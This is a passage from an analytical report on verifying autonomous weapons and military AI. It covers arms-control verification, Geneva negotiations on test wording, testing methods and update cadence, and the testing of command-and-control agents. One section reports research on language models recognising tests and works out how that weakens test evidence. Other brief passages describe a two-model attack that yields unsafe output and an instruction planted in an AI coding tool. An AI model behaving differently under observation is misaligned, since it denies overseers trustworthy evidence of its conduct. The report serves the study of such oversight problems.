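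The delay also matters because a check nine months later cannot deny a cheater the benefit of a violation in a six-week war, though it might deter a government that cares about its reputation or fears sanctions. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wanted treaty verification to catch a serious violation in time to deny the cheater that benefit. Altmann himself writes that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

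### What the wreckage can add

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes looking for evidence on the battlefield, where armies lose drones in large numbers. Investigators could recover flight logs, video and electronic parts. A drone with no means of receiving commands would be strong evidence of autonomy. Intercepted orders, very fast reactions and hundreds of drones adapting together would also suggest autonomy, although drones following programmed routes can resemble a swarm.

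Evidence from drone wreckage could expose an unregistered weapon, which secure records would miss. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and the enemy usually reaches the wreckage first and may tamper with it. Investigators might also recover a drone that could operate with or without human control, and find nothing to show which mode it was in.

Past cases suggest that such checks would be difficult. Kallenborn cites a 2021 UN report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied the allegation but acknowledged that Turkish systems could work that way. Published accounts also conflict on how autonomous the Hornet is.

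### How often do states agree to checks?

Two analyses from a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026 suggest that independent checks are uncommon in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, not even a procedure for raising concerns. States made 17 agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

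The researchers describe agreements without enforcement as fragile, though Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. Those weapons offer little military advantage, so states give up little by obeying the bans. Autonomous weapons are more tempting, so a state would be unwise to expect the same restraint without checks.

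*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the checks in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose at a two-day event, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference. Agreements among many states had weaker checks even when the weapons were equally dangerous. This suggests that two navies might agree to inspect each other's boats before the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons produce a worldwide inspection system. When states can reach an agreement may also depend on domestic politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make agreement between adversaries possible.

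### Could a state prove that it tests its weapons?

A promise to test weapons would restrict states less than a ban, because they could keep the weapons. Mittelsteadt mentions rules on how thoroughly states test weapons as an option but does not study them. The methods for checking weapons and records suggest three ways a state might prove it had tested a munition.

*Witnessed tests* are the simplest method. Inspectors from the rival state could pick munitions at random from a depot and watch them fly 300 sorties among buses and ambulances. If none attacked a civilian vehicle, the result would rule out an attack rate above about one in 100 sorties under those conditions. The test would also need a dummy target that both states had agreed on, because a munition that never attacks anything would otherwise pass. The owner would not have to reveal how well the munition finds radar vehicles under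 netting, which is what the rival's army would most like to know.

Inspectors watching a test would still see the munition's speed and search pattern. Researchers working on nuclear warheads have a partial answer, the *information barrier*, which *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes as a way to remove sensitive information from a measurement and pass on the rest. Sealed equipment might report only whether the munition attacked each vehicle. Both sides would have to trust that equipment. They would also need a neutral body to choose the test scenes, since the owner would favour easy ones and the rival could choose ones that probe for weaknesses.

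*Sealed evidence* would let a state test in private. The army would give a neutral body a hash of each test report as soon as the report was finished, and open the reports only if a dispute arose. If one of its munitions hit a rival's radar station, the army could reveal reports sealed a year earlier showing that this version sometimes strayed when someone jammed its navigation. That would help persuade the rival that the attack was an accident. Each hash could incorporate the previous one, so that a missing report would leave a visible break and the army could not run ten trials and reveal only the best. But sealing would not make the original reports honest, and an army could hold its worst trials without recording them.

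*Cryptographic proof* could in principle protect the software as well. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The army would first hand over a hash of its recognition network. A neutral body would then choose 3,000 new pictures of civilian vehicles, and the army would run the network on them and return the number of mistakes, along with a proof that the network matching the hash had produced that result. The hash has to come first because an army that had already seen the pictures could train the network to pass.

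Such a proof would leave the rival with two doubts. First, processing pictures is only part of a sortie, and the mix of pictures used in the proof may not resemble what the weapon would see in a war. Second, the army might load a different network into its munitions. Inspecting munitions picked at random from a depot would help with the second problem, but only until the next update.

These methods could affect what a rival does, but they would not settle how much testing is adequate, since neither the United States nor China publishes a pass mark. In the earlier stag hunt, a state should certify if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Suppose its initial estimate is 40 per cent, and it expects a rival that certifies to accept witnessed tests 60 per cent of the time and one that does not to accept them 20 per cent of the time. If the rival accepts and its munitions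 pass, the estimate rises to at least 67 per cent, and the state should certify too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the state would skip certification even with perfect proof that its rival had certified.

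## What have states agreed about testing autonomous weapons?

States have not agreed on how much testing is adequate, but they could do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that prohibits or restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Anews reports that an expert group will develop the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

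### Who wants a treaty?

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference start formal negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiations by September, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

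The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China told the same meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, China said the weapons it would prohibit have five features, including that nobody can stop them and that they keep learning by themselves. The loitering munition would not fit that description, because its network stops learning before launch.

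The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome in November. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would also limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would rule out targets such as a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. The restriction would make testing easier, since engineers would need to show that the weapon recognises a kind of object, but not that it can determine how people are using that object.

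Votes in the UN General Assembly suggest wider support. According to the ICRC, 163 states supported a resolution that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved in October 2026, up from 156 for the previous year's. But Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, called the 2025 text "a modest approach" that did not prejudge the Geneva talks. The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. An instrument need not be binding, so a government could vote for the resolution and still oppose a treaty.

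The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned in March that some countries might write a treaty elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. If such a treaty required thorough testing and the largest military powers stayed out, its members would bear a burden that those powers did not, creating the asymmetry Dahm feared.

### How the wording on tests changed

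The group will probably start from the set of elements it adopted by consensus on 4 September, after nine months of repeated changes to their wording. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its December draft, states "should" ensure that the people responsible for a weapon understand its capabilities, limits and likely effects. They would do this partly through testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers at a January consultation objected to testing, training and legal reviews being only recommendations.

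July's draft was more demanding. According to the ICRC, it called for tests in realistic and variable environments, and the functions that identify, select and engage targets had to be adequately predictable and reliable. By 2 September the words "realistic", "variable" and "adequately" had gone from these clauses. A machine-made transcript, in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that day's argument:

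| Disputed wording | Who wanted what | What it would change for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| "Realistic" simulations | Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the word; Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary" | How closely the simulator must match combat |
| "Representative" environments | Mexico could accept it; Utrecht University proposed "representative and anticipated" | Which landscapes the trials must cover |
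| "Adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable | Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted a qualifier | Whether some unpredictability is tolerable |
| "Substantial" or "material" modification | Britain and Mozambique preferred "material" | Whether a retrained network needs a new review |
| "Traceable" | Spain and Peru wanted it; Britain preferred to refer only to explainability | Whether the army can reconstruct why it attacked |

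"Representative" is the most useful of these words because a simulator could reproduce one desert perfectly and still miss the mix of conditions in a war. Britain's point is also fair, because an army may be able to establish what a simple weapon does without simulation. In March, *Box IV* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cautioned against relying on "realistic simulations".

On 3 September the chair kept the terms about predictability and explained what they meant, but softened the sentence that introduced them, according to the United Nations transcript. States would only have to ensure that a weapon can be understood, since they can hardly guarantee that anyone understands it. An army might therefore meet the requirement with test reports that none of its commanders had read. The adopted report keeps the softened requirement but omits all references to predictability,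 reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It does not list testing among the deletions, so some form of the testing clause probably survived.

Before the deletions, Utrecht University's delegation had argued that other paragraphs already contained much of the same substance. The drafts prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, so in effect they required predictability. An army that doesn't know how often its munition attacks civilian vehicles such as buses would struggle to comply. The rest of the text covered traceability less well, so the delegation proposed that states keep operational logs.

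That prohibition applies only when a state uses the weapon. An earlier paragraph said that states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed it because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Without that paragraph, the elements do less to stop a state from stockpiling lightly tested munitions and waiting until war breaks out to decide whether they are good enough.

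The chair also chose the word "material" to describe modifications that require a new review. Britain had pointed out that lawyers know this term better than "substantial", but it is still unclear whether the munition's monthly retraining would require a new review. The state that retrained the network would decide for itself whether the change was material.

The wording on human judgement and control is easier to turn into tests. December's draft suggested limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, along with a way to deactivate the weapon or make it destroy itself. A run-time monitor can enforce most of those limits. The adopted report still sets out measures of control. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that it does not read these measures as requiring constant control or as excluding functions that a person authorised in advance.

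### Could one state check another under this text?

The December draft would not let one state inspect another's weapons or test records. It encouraged states to exchange their practices on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Each state would investigate possible violations itself, and in September the chair shortened the paragraph on these investigations to avoid interfering in internal matters. Türkiye said nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

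Britain argued that states could build international confidence in their reviews of these weapons by sharing how they conduct them. This might work among allies, but a rival can describe excellent procedures without following them. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to certify its weapons. If 95 per cent of states that certify would publish a reassuring account of their procedures, and so would 80 per cent of those that don't, reading such an account should raise the state's estimate only to 44 per cent. That is below the 50 per cent at which the state should certify its own weapons in the stag hunt. Witnessed tests are harder to fake and could raise the estimate above 50 per cent.

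### Declarations outside Geneva

The United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree that military AI should undergo appropriate and rigorous testing for well-defined uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or is continuously updated, they should make sure that the changes have not degraded critical safety features. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses almost the same words about safety features, so the declaration added little to the Pentagon's own rules. The declaration is not legally binding and has no pass mark or system of checks.

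The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three more texts. The first, from The Hague in 2023, describes the dilemma behind the asymmetry claim, which is that states may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly but may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing. About 60 states supported it, including the United States and China. A similar number, not including China, endorsed the second text in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed the third text.

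| Text | What it contains on testing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | A warning against adopting AI without enough testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Rigorous testing for defined uses, throughout a system's life | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safeguards against malfunctions | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Robust testing | No | No | No |
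| Geneva elements, 2026 | Use and effects that "can be understood" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only text that all three powers accepted is among the least demanding. A British or Dutch officer can point to several promises to test, but can learn little from them about what Russia or China will do.

### The United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An early version of the US declaration included a similar commitment, but its drafters removed it before states endorsed the final text. The leaders' statement covers only that decision, not the software that informs it, and includes no means of checking compliance. A president with full control of the launch order could still give it because a poorly tested program had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.

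After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If the channel covers military systems, a government could use it to report, before the other side retaliated, that a munition had malfunctioned. Whether the other side believed this would still depend on what it knew about the munition.

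### Measures short of a treaty

Confidence-building measures are steps that make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret without limiting what weapons it owns. Shared test standards would help states understand each other's claims. Suppose two states each announce 3,000 sorties without a failure, but one counts an attack on a bus as a failure and the other counts only crashes. Their announcements are hard to compare. A common standard could settle the definitions while letting states keep their results secret. In 2025 Brazil submitted a paper on using a standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association, as a building block for confidence-building measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

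Shared standards could also make skipping certification less attractive by shortening the delay it causes. If allies accepted each other's trials and cut certification from two years to 18 months, the certified force in the earlier comparison of two munitions would overtake the uncertified one after 5.1 years instead of 6.8. Rivals are unlikely to pool their trials, so allies would get most of this benefit.

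*Notices of exercises* could stop a neighbour from mistaking a large trial for an attack. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement among European and North American states, governments announce exercises of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead. A trial of 500 autonomous drones might need only 60 people, so states would have to set a threshold for machines as well. The neighbour would also learn from a notice when to point its satellites at the range, so notices, like a ban, could lead a secretive army to test less.

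*Incident procedures* have a good precedent in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. A rule against using targeting radar in peacetime would prevent the clash in the strait, where one navy's boats treated the other's radar as the start of an attack. It would also improve testing, because each navy could test its boats against agreed behaviour instead of guessing how the other's boats would behave.

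Procedures that make accidents less dangerous can encourage a state to skip certification. In the two-state game, a state that loses 45 units from failures and accidents should do whatever its rival does. If a hotline reduces that loss to 35, less than the 40 units gained from being ahead, the state should skip certification whatever its rival does. The hotline helps two states that would both have skipped certification anyway, since each loses 35 units instead of 45, but it hurts two that would both have certified, since each now loses 35 instead of nothing. States could avoid this harm by requiring a navy that reports a misfire to open its sealed test records for that version of the software before the other side treats the attack as an accident.

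## Can verification keep pace with autonomy?

A test record covers only one version of the software, and an armed force at war may replace that version within weeks. Verification keeps pace with a system if engineers can produce enough new evidence after each change before the next one.

Suppose the loitering munition needs 3,000 sorties without a failure, the army flies 100 a week, and developers update the software every two weeks. Rebuilding the evidence after an update would take 30 weeks, but the army completes only 200 sorties before the next version puts their relevance in doubt. Even if all 200 are free of failures, they rule out only a failure rate above about one in 67. To complete 3,000 sorties between updates, the army would have to fly 1,500 a week.

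The army could instead pick one version, test it for 30 weeks and then field it. By then developers would have finished 15 newer versions, and soldiers would be using software that was well tested but older than the enemy's latest decoys.

### Cutting the work after an update

An update rarely changes everything, so discarding all the old evidence is wasteful. Suppose engineers can justify counting each sortie by the previous version as a fraction *w* of a new one, and they apply the same discount again at every later update. Just before each update, the evidence then settles at

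200 + 200*w* + 200*w*² + … = 200/(1 − *w*)

sorties. If old sorties count for half, the total is 400, and if they count for 80 per cent it is 1,000. To reach 3,000, *w* has to be at least 93.3 per cent. Engineers could defend that figure for an update that only redraws the operator's map. It would be hard to defend for a retrained network, whose mistakes may have changed in ways nobody has looked for.

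Modular design makes it easier to identify which evidence stays valid after an update. If the recognition network cannot alter the navigation software, retraining the network does not affect the proof that the munition stays in its box. In the earlier assurance case, only the claim about mistaken attacks would need new evidence. The original evidence took 300 trials, and repeating them at 100 a week would take three weeks, which is still a week too long. The engineers would also need evidence that the modules are separate, like the proofs of the isolation that confined hackers to the helicopter's camera partition.

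An article in War on the Rocks recommends isolated software enclaves with read-only access to live mission data, where engineers can try new programs without endangering safety functions. It warns that crewed platforms without such enclaves will miss out on AI-accelerated development, while small and uncrewed platforms with lighter assurance requirements pull ahead. The asymmetry Dahm described would then exist within a single force.

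Recorded footage can replace some test flights. Engineers can run footage from earlier sorties through a new network in an evening and see whether it would have selected a bus as a target. But the footage shows only what the camera recorded while the old version was steering. If the new network would have turned the munition towards a different vehicle, the engineers need a simulator to model what would have happened next.

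Engineers also have to validate the simulator, but the evidence they gather for it still counts after the munition is updated. Suppose they compare every real sortie with the simulator's prediction and never find a serious disagreement. After two weeks, 200 comparisons rule out serious disagreement on more than one sortie in 67. After 30 weeks, 3,000 comparisons across 15 versions lower that limit to one in 1,000, and the army could test the next version mainly in simulation. This works only while new versions get into the same kinds of situation as old ones and the simulator includes what the enemy is currently doing.

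| After an update, the army | Real sorties needed | Time at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats every test | 3,000 | 30 weeks |
| Retests only recognition | 300 | 3 weeks |
| Retests recognition, half of it on recordings | 150 | 1.5 weeks |
| Uses a validated simulator, with 50 flights as a check | 50 | Half a week |

### Agents in a headquarters

These savings depend on knowing what changed, which is much harder with a language-model agent. In this kind of program, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses its own steps in a task and uses other software as tools. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. The network's agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options.

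Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked whether existing methods could support such a promise. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them that agents weaken:

| What testers usually assume | What can happen with an agent |
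|---|---|
| One case can stand for a class of similar cases | Reassigning a repair unit is harmless, but reassigning the unit that screens the main attack is not |
| Testers choose the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| The connections to other systems are fixed | It gains tools and databases after approval |
| Repeated trials come from a stable process | The same request produces different plans |
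| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Accumulated memory alters its behaviour |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Three agents each produce a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables |
| An operator can step in | Recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them |

An agent that recommends where to launch loitering munitions might take 50 steps to do so. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently, it completes the whole task correctly only 61 per cent of the time. This calculation is too simple, because each step's output becomes the next step's input, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Testers who check only the final recommendation may also miss a dangerous step along the way.

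Memory is the biggest obstacle to verification keeping pace with autonomy. An agent that carries notes from one watch to the next changes every few hours, even though nobody has installed an update and the paperwork still lists the certified version. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes its own guesses to the next watch along with the sightings. Wiping its memory every night would restore the tested version but remove much of the reason for having the agent. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and running it on samples of live inputs to measure how far the fielded system has drifted, although a difference between the two would not show which was right.

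Evidence that agents are safe individually can also fail to hold when they are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3 per cent of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using both.

The study concludes that narrower claims may still be supportable as methods mature. For the launch-planning agent, a checker could block any search area outside a listed zone, require a sighting less than an hour old for each recommendation, and prevent the agent from issuing orders. Testers could also measure how much its plans vary between runs, but none of this would establish that a plan was wise. The study infers these difficulties from how agents work and does not test any military agent. Still, it is hard to see how an agent could accumulate memory and remain the system that testers examined.

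### When a model recognises the test

Verification is also harder if an agent behaves differently under test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 language models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. Within each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

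The transcripts came mostly from chats, coding and standard benchmarks, so the figures may not carry over to a military headquarters. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and did not measure whether a model notices a test unprompted or changes its behavior in response. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was being tested.

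Take the worst case. Let *p* be the rate at which an agent does something harmful in real use, let *r* be the chance that it recognises a test, and suppose it never misbehaves when it does. Testers then observe a failure rate of only (1 − *r*)*p*, so *n* clean trials support the claim

*p* < 3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)]

If the agent recognises none of the tests, 3,000 clean trials give a bound of one in 1,000. The bound rises to one in 100 if the agent recognises 90 per cent of tests, and to one in ten if it recognises 99 per cent. If it recognises every test, testers learn nothing about its conduct in use, even from a million clean trials. Nobody has publicly shown a military agent behaving like this, but testers who cannot estimate *r* do not know which bound applies. They cannot use *EvalDetectBench* scores in place of *r*, because those scores measure how well a model ranks transcripts when asked.

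One remedy is to disguise the test, but this is difficult in a headquarters. A peacetime exercise has to simulate a war, and an agent with access to live intelligence could discover that the war is not real. Cutting off that access would mean testing the agent without a tool it will have in use. Researchers have also changed models' behaviour by suppressing internal signals associated with test recognition. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies do not normally give to outsiders, but an armed force could make that access a condition of purchase.

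The munition's recognition network is easier to test because its training does not reward behaving differently under observation. It may perform better on a test range because the background is familiar, but testers can change the background and measure the effect.

### Code, tests and proofs written by AI

AI can help engineers produce verification evidence faster, but it also helps developers write more software that needs verification. Suppose a team takes ten days to write an update and 20 to review and test it. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the team can write ten times as many updates, but each still takes 20 days to review and test.

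The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) addresses part of this problem. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed it on 31 August and it took effect on 8 September, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The instruction encourages developers to use AI but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and teams must record which models they used to write or test the software. Prototypes developed with research money are exempt until they enter acquisition or operational use.

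Human review is slow, and reviewers may have to read a lot of code that they then reject. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, Leroy Mrozowski, the software modernisation lead at a US Navy weapons centre, says teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before production. If that share is by volume, reviewers read more than three lines for each one they keep. The figure does not show how much of the rejected code was faulty, or how many faults remained in the code they accepted.

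AI-written tests come under the same rule, which is sensible because a model can repeat in a test the mistake it made in the code. If its code starts the munition's two-hour limit when the battery switches on instead of at launch, its test may do the same, and the faulty code would pass. Language models can also grade other models' work, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions, raised such graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. They consider AI graders better suited to exploring results and deciding what people should look at than to certification.

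Proofs have an advantage over tests here because a small, trusted program can check a finished proof, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Engineers would still have to read the statement it proves, because a proof that a munition never leaves its permitted area is worthless if another part of the software can change that area. The method is promising, but there does not appear to be a published case in which AI-written proofs have shortened the certification of a weapon.

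An independent checker also offers some protection when the AI tool that writes the code changes. War on the Rocks reports that one AI coding tool receives several updates a week. In July 2025 an attacker slipped an instruction to wipe users' systems into the official version of another tool, which had more than 964,000 installations. Only an error in the attacker's code prevented damage.

### Testing continuously and after fielding

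The Department of War's instruction also calls for continuous testing throughout a program's life. Software platforms must share evidence such as security scans in machine-readable form, and officials elsewhere in the department must accept it instead of repeating the assessment. This should remove much duplicated work. But a security scan, even if valid for every user, does not show whether a munition can recognise vehicles in a new theatre.

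Frequent testing can mislead an authority that forgets how many versions it has rejected. Suppose each update must pass a simulated trial, and a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If developers submit a bad version every two weeks and each result is independent, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one will pass within a year. The authority could counter this by requiring any version that passes to pass a second trial with new cases.

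Monitoring after fielding can supply evidence that test ranges cannot. The instruction requires components to keep checking an AI system's performance while it is in operation. An army could release a new version in stages, issuing it first to 100 of its 10,000 munitions. If a fault occurs on one sortie in 20, the chance of seeing it at least once in those 100 flights is more than 99 per cent. If it occurs on one sortie in 1,000, the chance is about 10 per cent. Staged release therefore works well for common faults, but a rare one, such as an attack on a bus, will probably first appear after the whole force has the update.

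Monitors can miss gradual changes too. If recognition accuracy falls by half a percentage point a week, an alarm that compares each week with the last and sounds only for a drop of two points or more will not sound, even as accuracy falls 13 points in six months. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a fixed reference. They also want approvals to have expiry conditions and a named owner, so that a system does not stay in service on outdated evidence simply because nobody has reviewed it.

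### Building limits in, or keeping them separate

In February 2026, DARPA began soliciting proposals for CLARA, a research programme that aims to make AI systems easier to verify from the start. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) says that the common practice of attaching logical components to a language model or similar system typically gives weak assurance. The programme would instead combine machine learning closely with automated reasoning, in which a computer derives conclusions from written rules and can prove each one.

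*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) requires AI systems to reach fully verifiable conclusions, with error rates no higher than those of the best existing methods. Computing time must not grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which is the usual obstacle. For example, describing how 600 true-or-false statements might depend on one another can take up to 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers. If the statements fall into 60 unrelated groups of ten, 61,440 numbers (60 × 2¹⁰) are enough. That saving disappears if the groups are related, as they might be if one jammer disrupted a munition's positioning, clock and radio link together.

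CLARA has no published results. A DARPA amendment (2026) gave an expected start date of 22 June 2026, and the plan has eight three-month stages, so the work would finish in mid-2028 if it began on time. Grosof lists cheaper testing only as a potential future benefit. The main practical success he cites is an earlier pilot that used written rules to check compliance with a banking regulation about a thousand times faster than people had. He gives the example of a built-in rule against attacking near a school bus. A proof could show that the system always obeys this rule when its camera software reports a bus, but not that the software reports every bus.

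In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) propose keeping an autonomous system's limits separate from its AI. They argue that programmes specify what a system must do but seldom treat what it must never do as a formal requirement. In their design, separate software enforces those prohibitions however often developers change the mission software, and engineers recheck every update against the same fixed list. They have in mind crewless submarines, which may be out of contact for long periods.

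Like any run-time monitor, this arrangement suits frequent updates but cannot enforce a rule that depends on recognising a bus. Absolute prohibitions can also conflict. If a submarine must never surface near shipping and must never sink with secret equipment aboard, its designers have to decide what it does when its battery fails under a shipping lane. The thesis is a conceptual study and includes no test of the design on a vehicle.

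DARPA's criticism of attached safeguards is fair when recognizing the danger depends on understanding what something means, as in the school bus case. For limits on position and time, a separate monitor is probably better, because the evidence that it works remains valid when the rest of the system changes. An armed force could use both approaches.

### Which systems can verification follow?

The answer depends less on how sophisticated a system is than on how rare its failures have to be, and on whether anyone can write down what counts as one:

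| System | What keeps changing | Can verification keep pace at present? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, height and flight time | Software outside the monitor | Yes |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its operator picked | Tracking software | Mostly, since many failures are common and soon visible |
| Munition that recognises listed vehicles in empty desert | Recognition network | Yes, with separate modules, recordings and a modest reliability target |
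| The same munition over a city | Network, surroundings and enemy decoys | No, for rare mistaken attacks |
| Agent that drafts options under fixed rules | Memory, tools and model | For the rules, but not for the quality of the options |
| Weapon that keeps learning in combat | Its behaviour, continuously | No |

Faster proofs alone will not let verification keep pace with autonomy in the city, because verifiers have improved mainly on properties that engineers can already state, and nobody can yet state in pixels what distinguishes a lawful target. A validated simulator might close the gap in peacetime, but in war an enemy can introduce a decoy faster than engineers can film it, model it and check the model. A weapon that learns continuously presents a different problem, because it never stays the same long enough to test.

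An armed force can also control how often each part of a system changes. It could let developers alter the map display daily and the recognition network monthly, but the geofence monitor only once a year. If the enemy's new netting makes a monthly update too slow, the force can send out the new network early and require an operator to confirm each target until there is enough evidence to support the change. The munition would remain useful as long as the operator's radio link survives the jamming.
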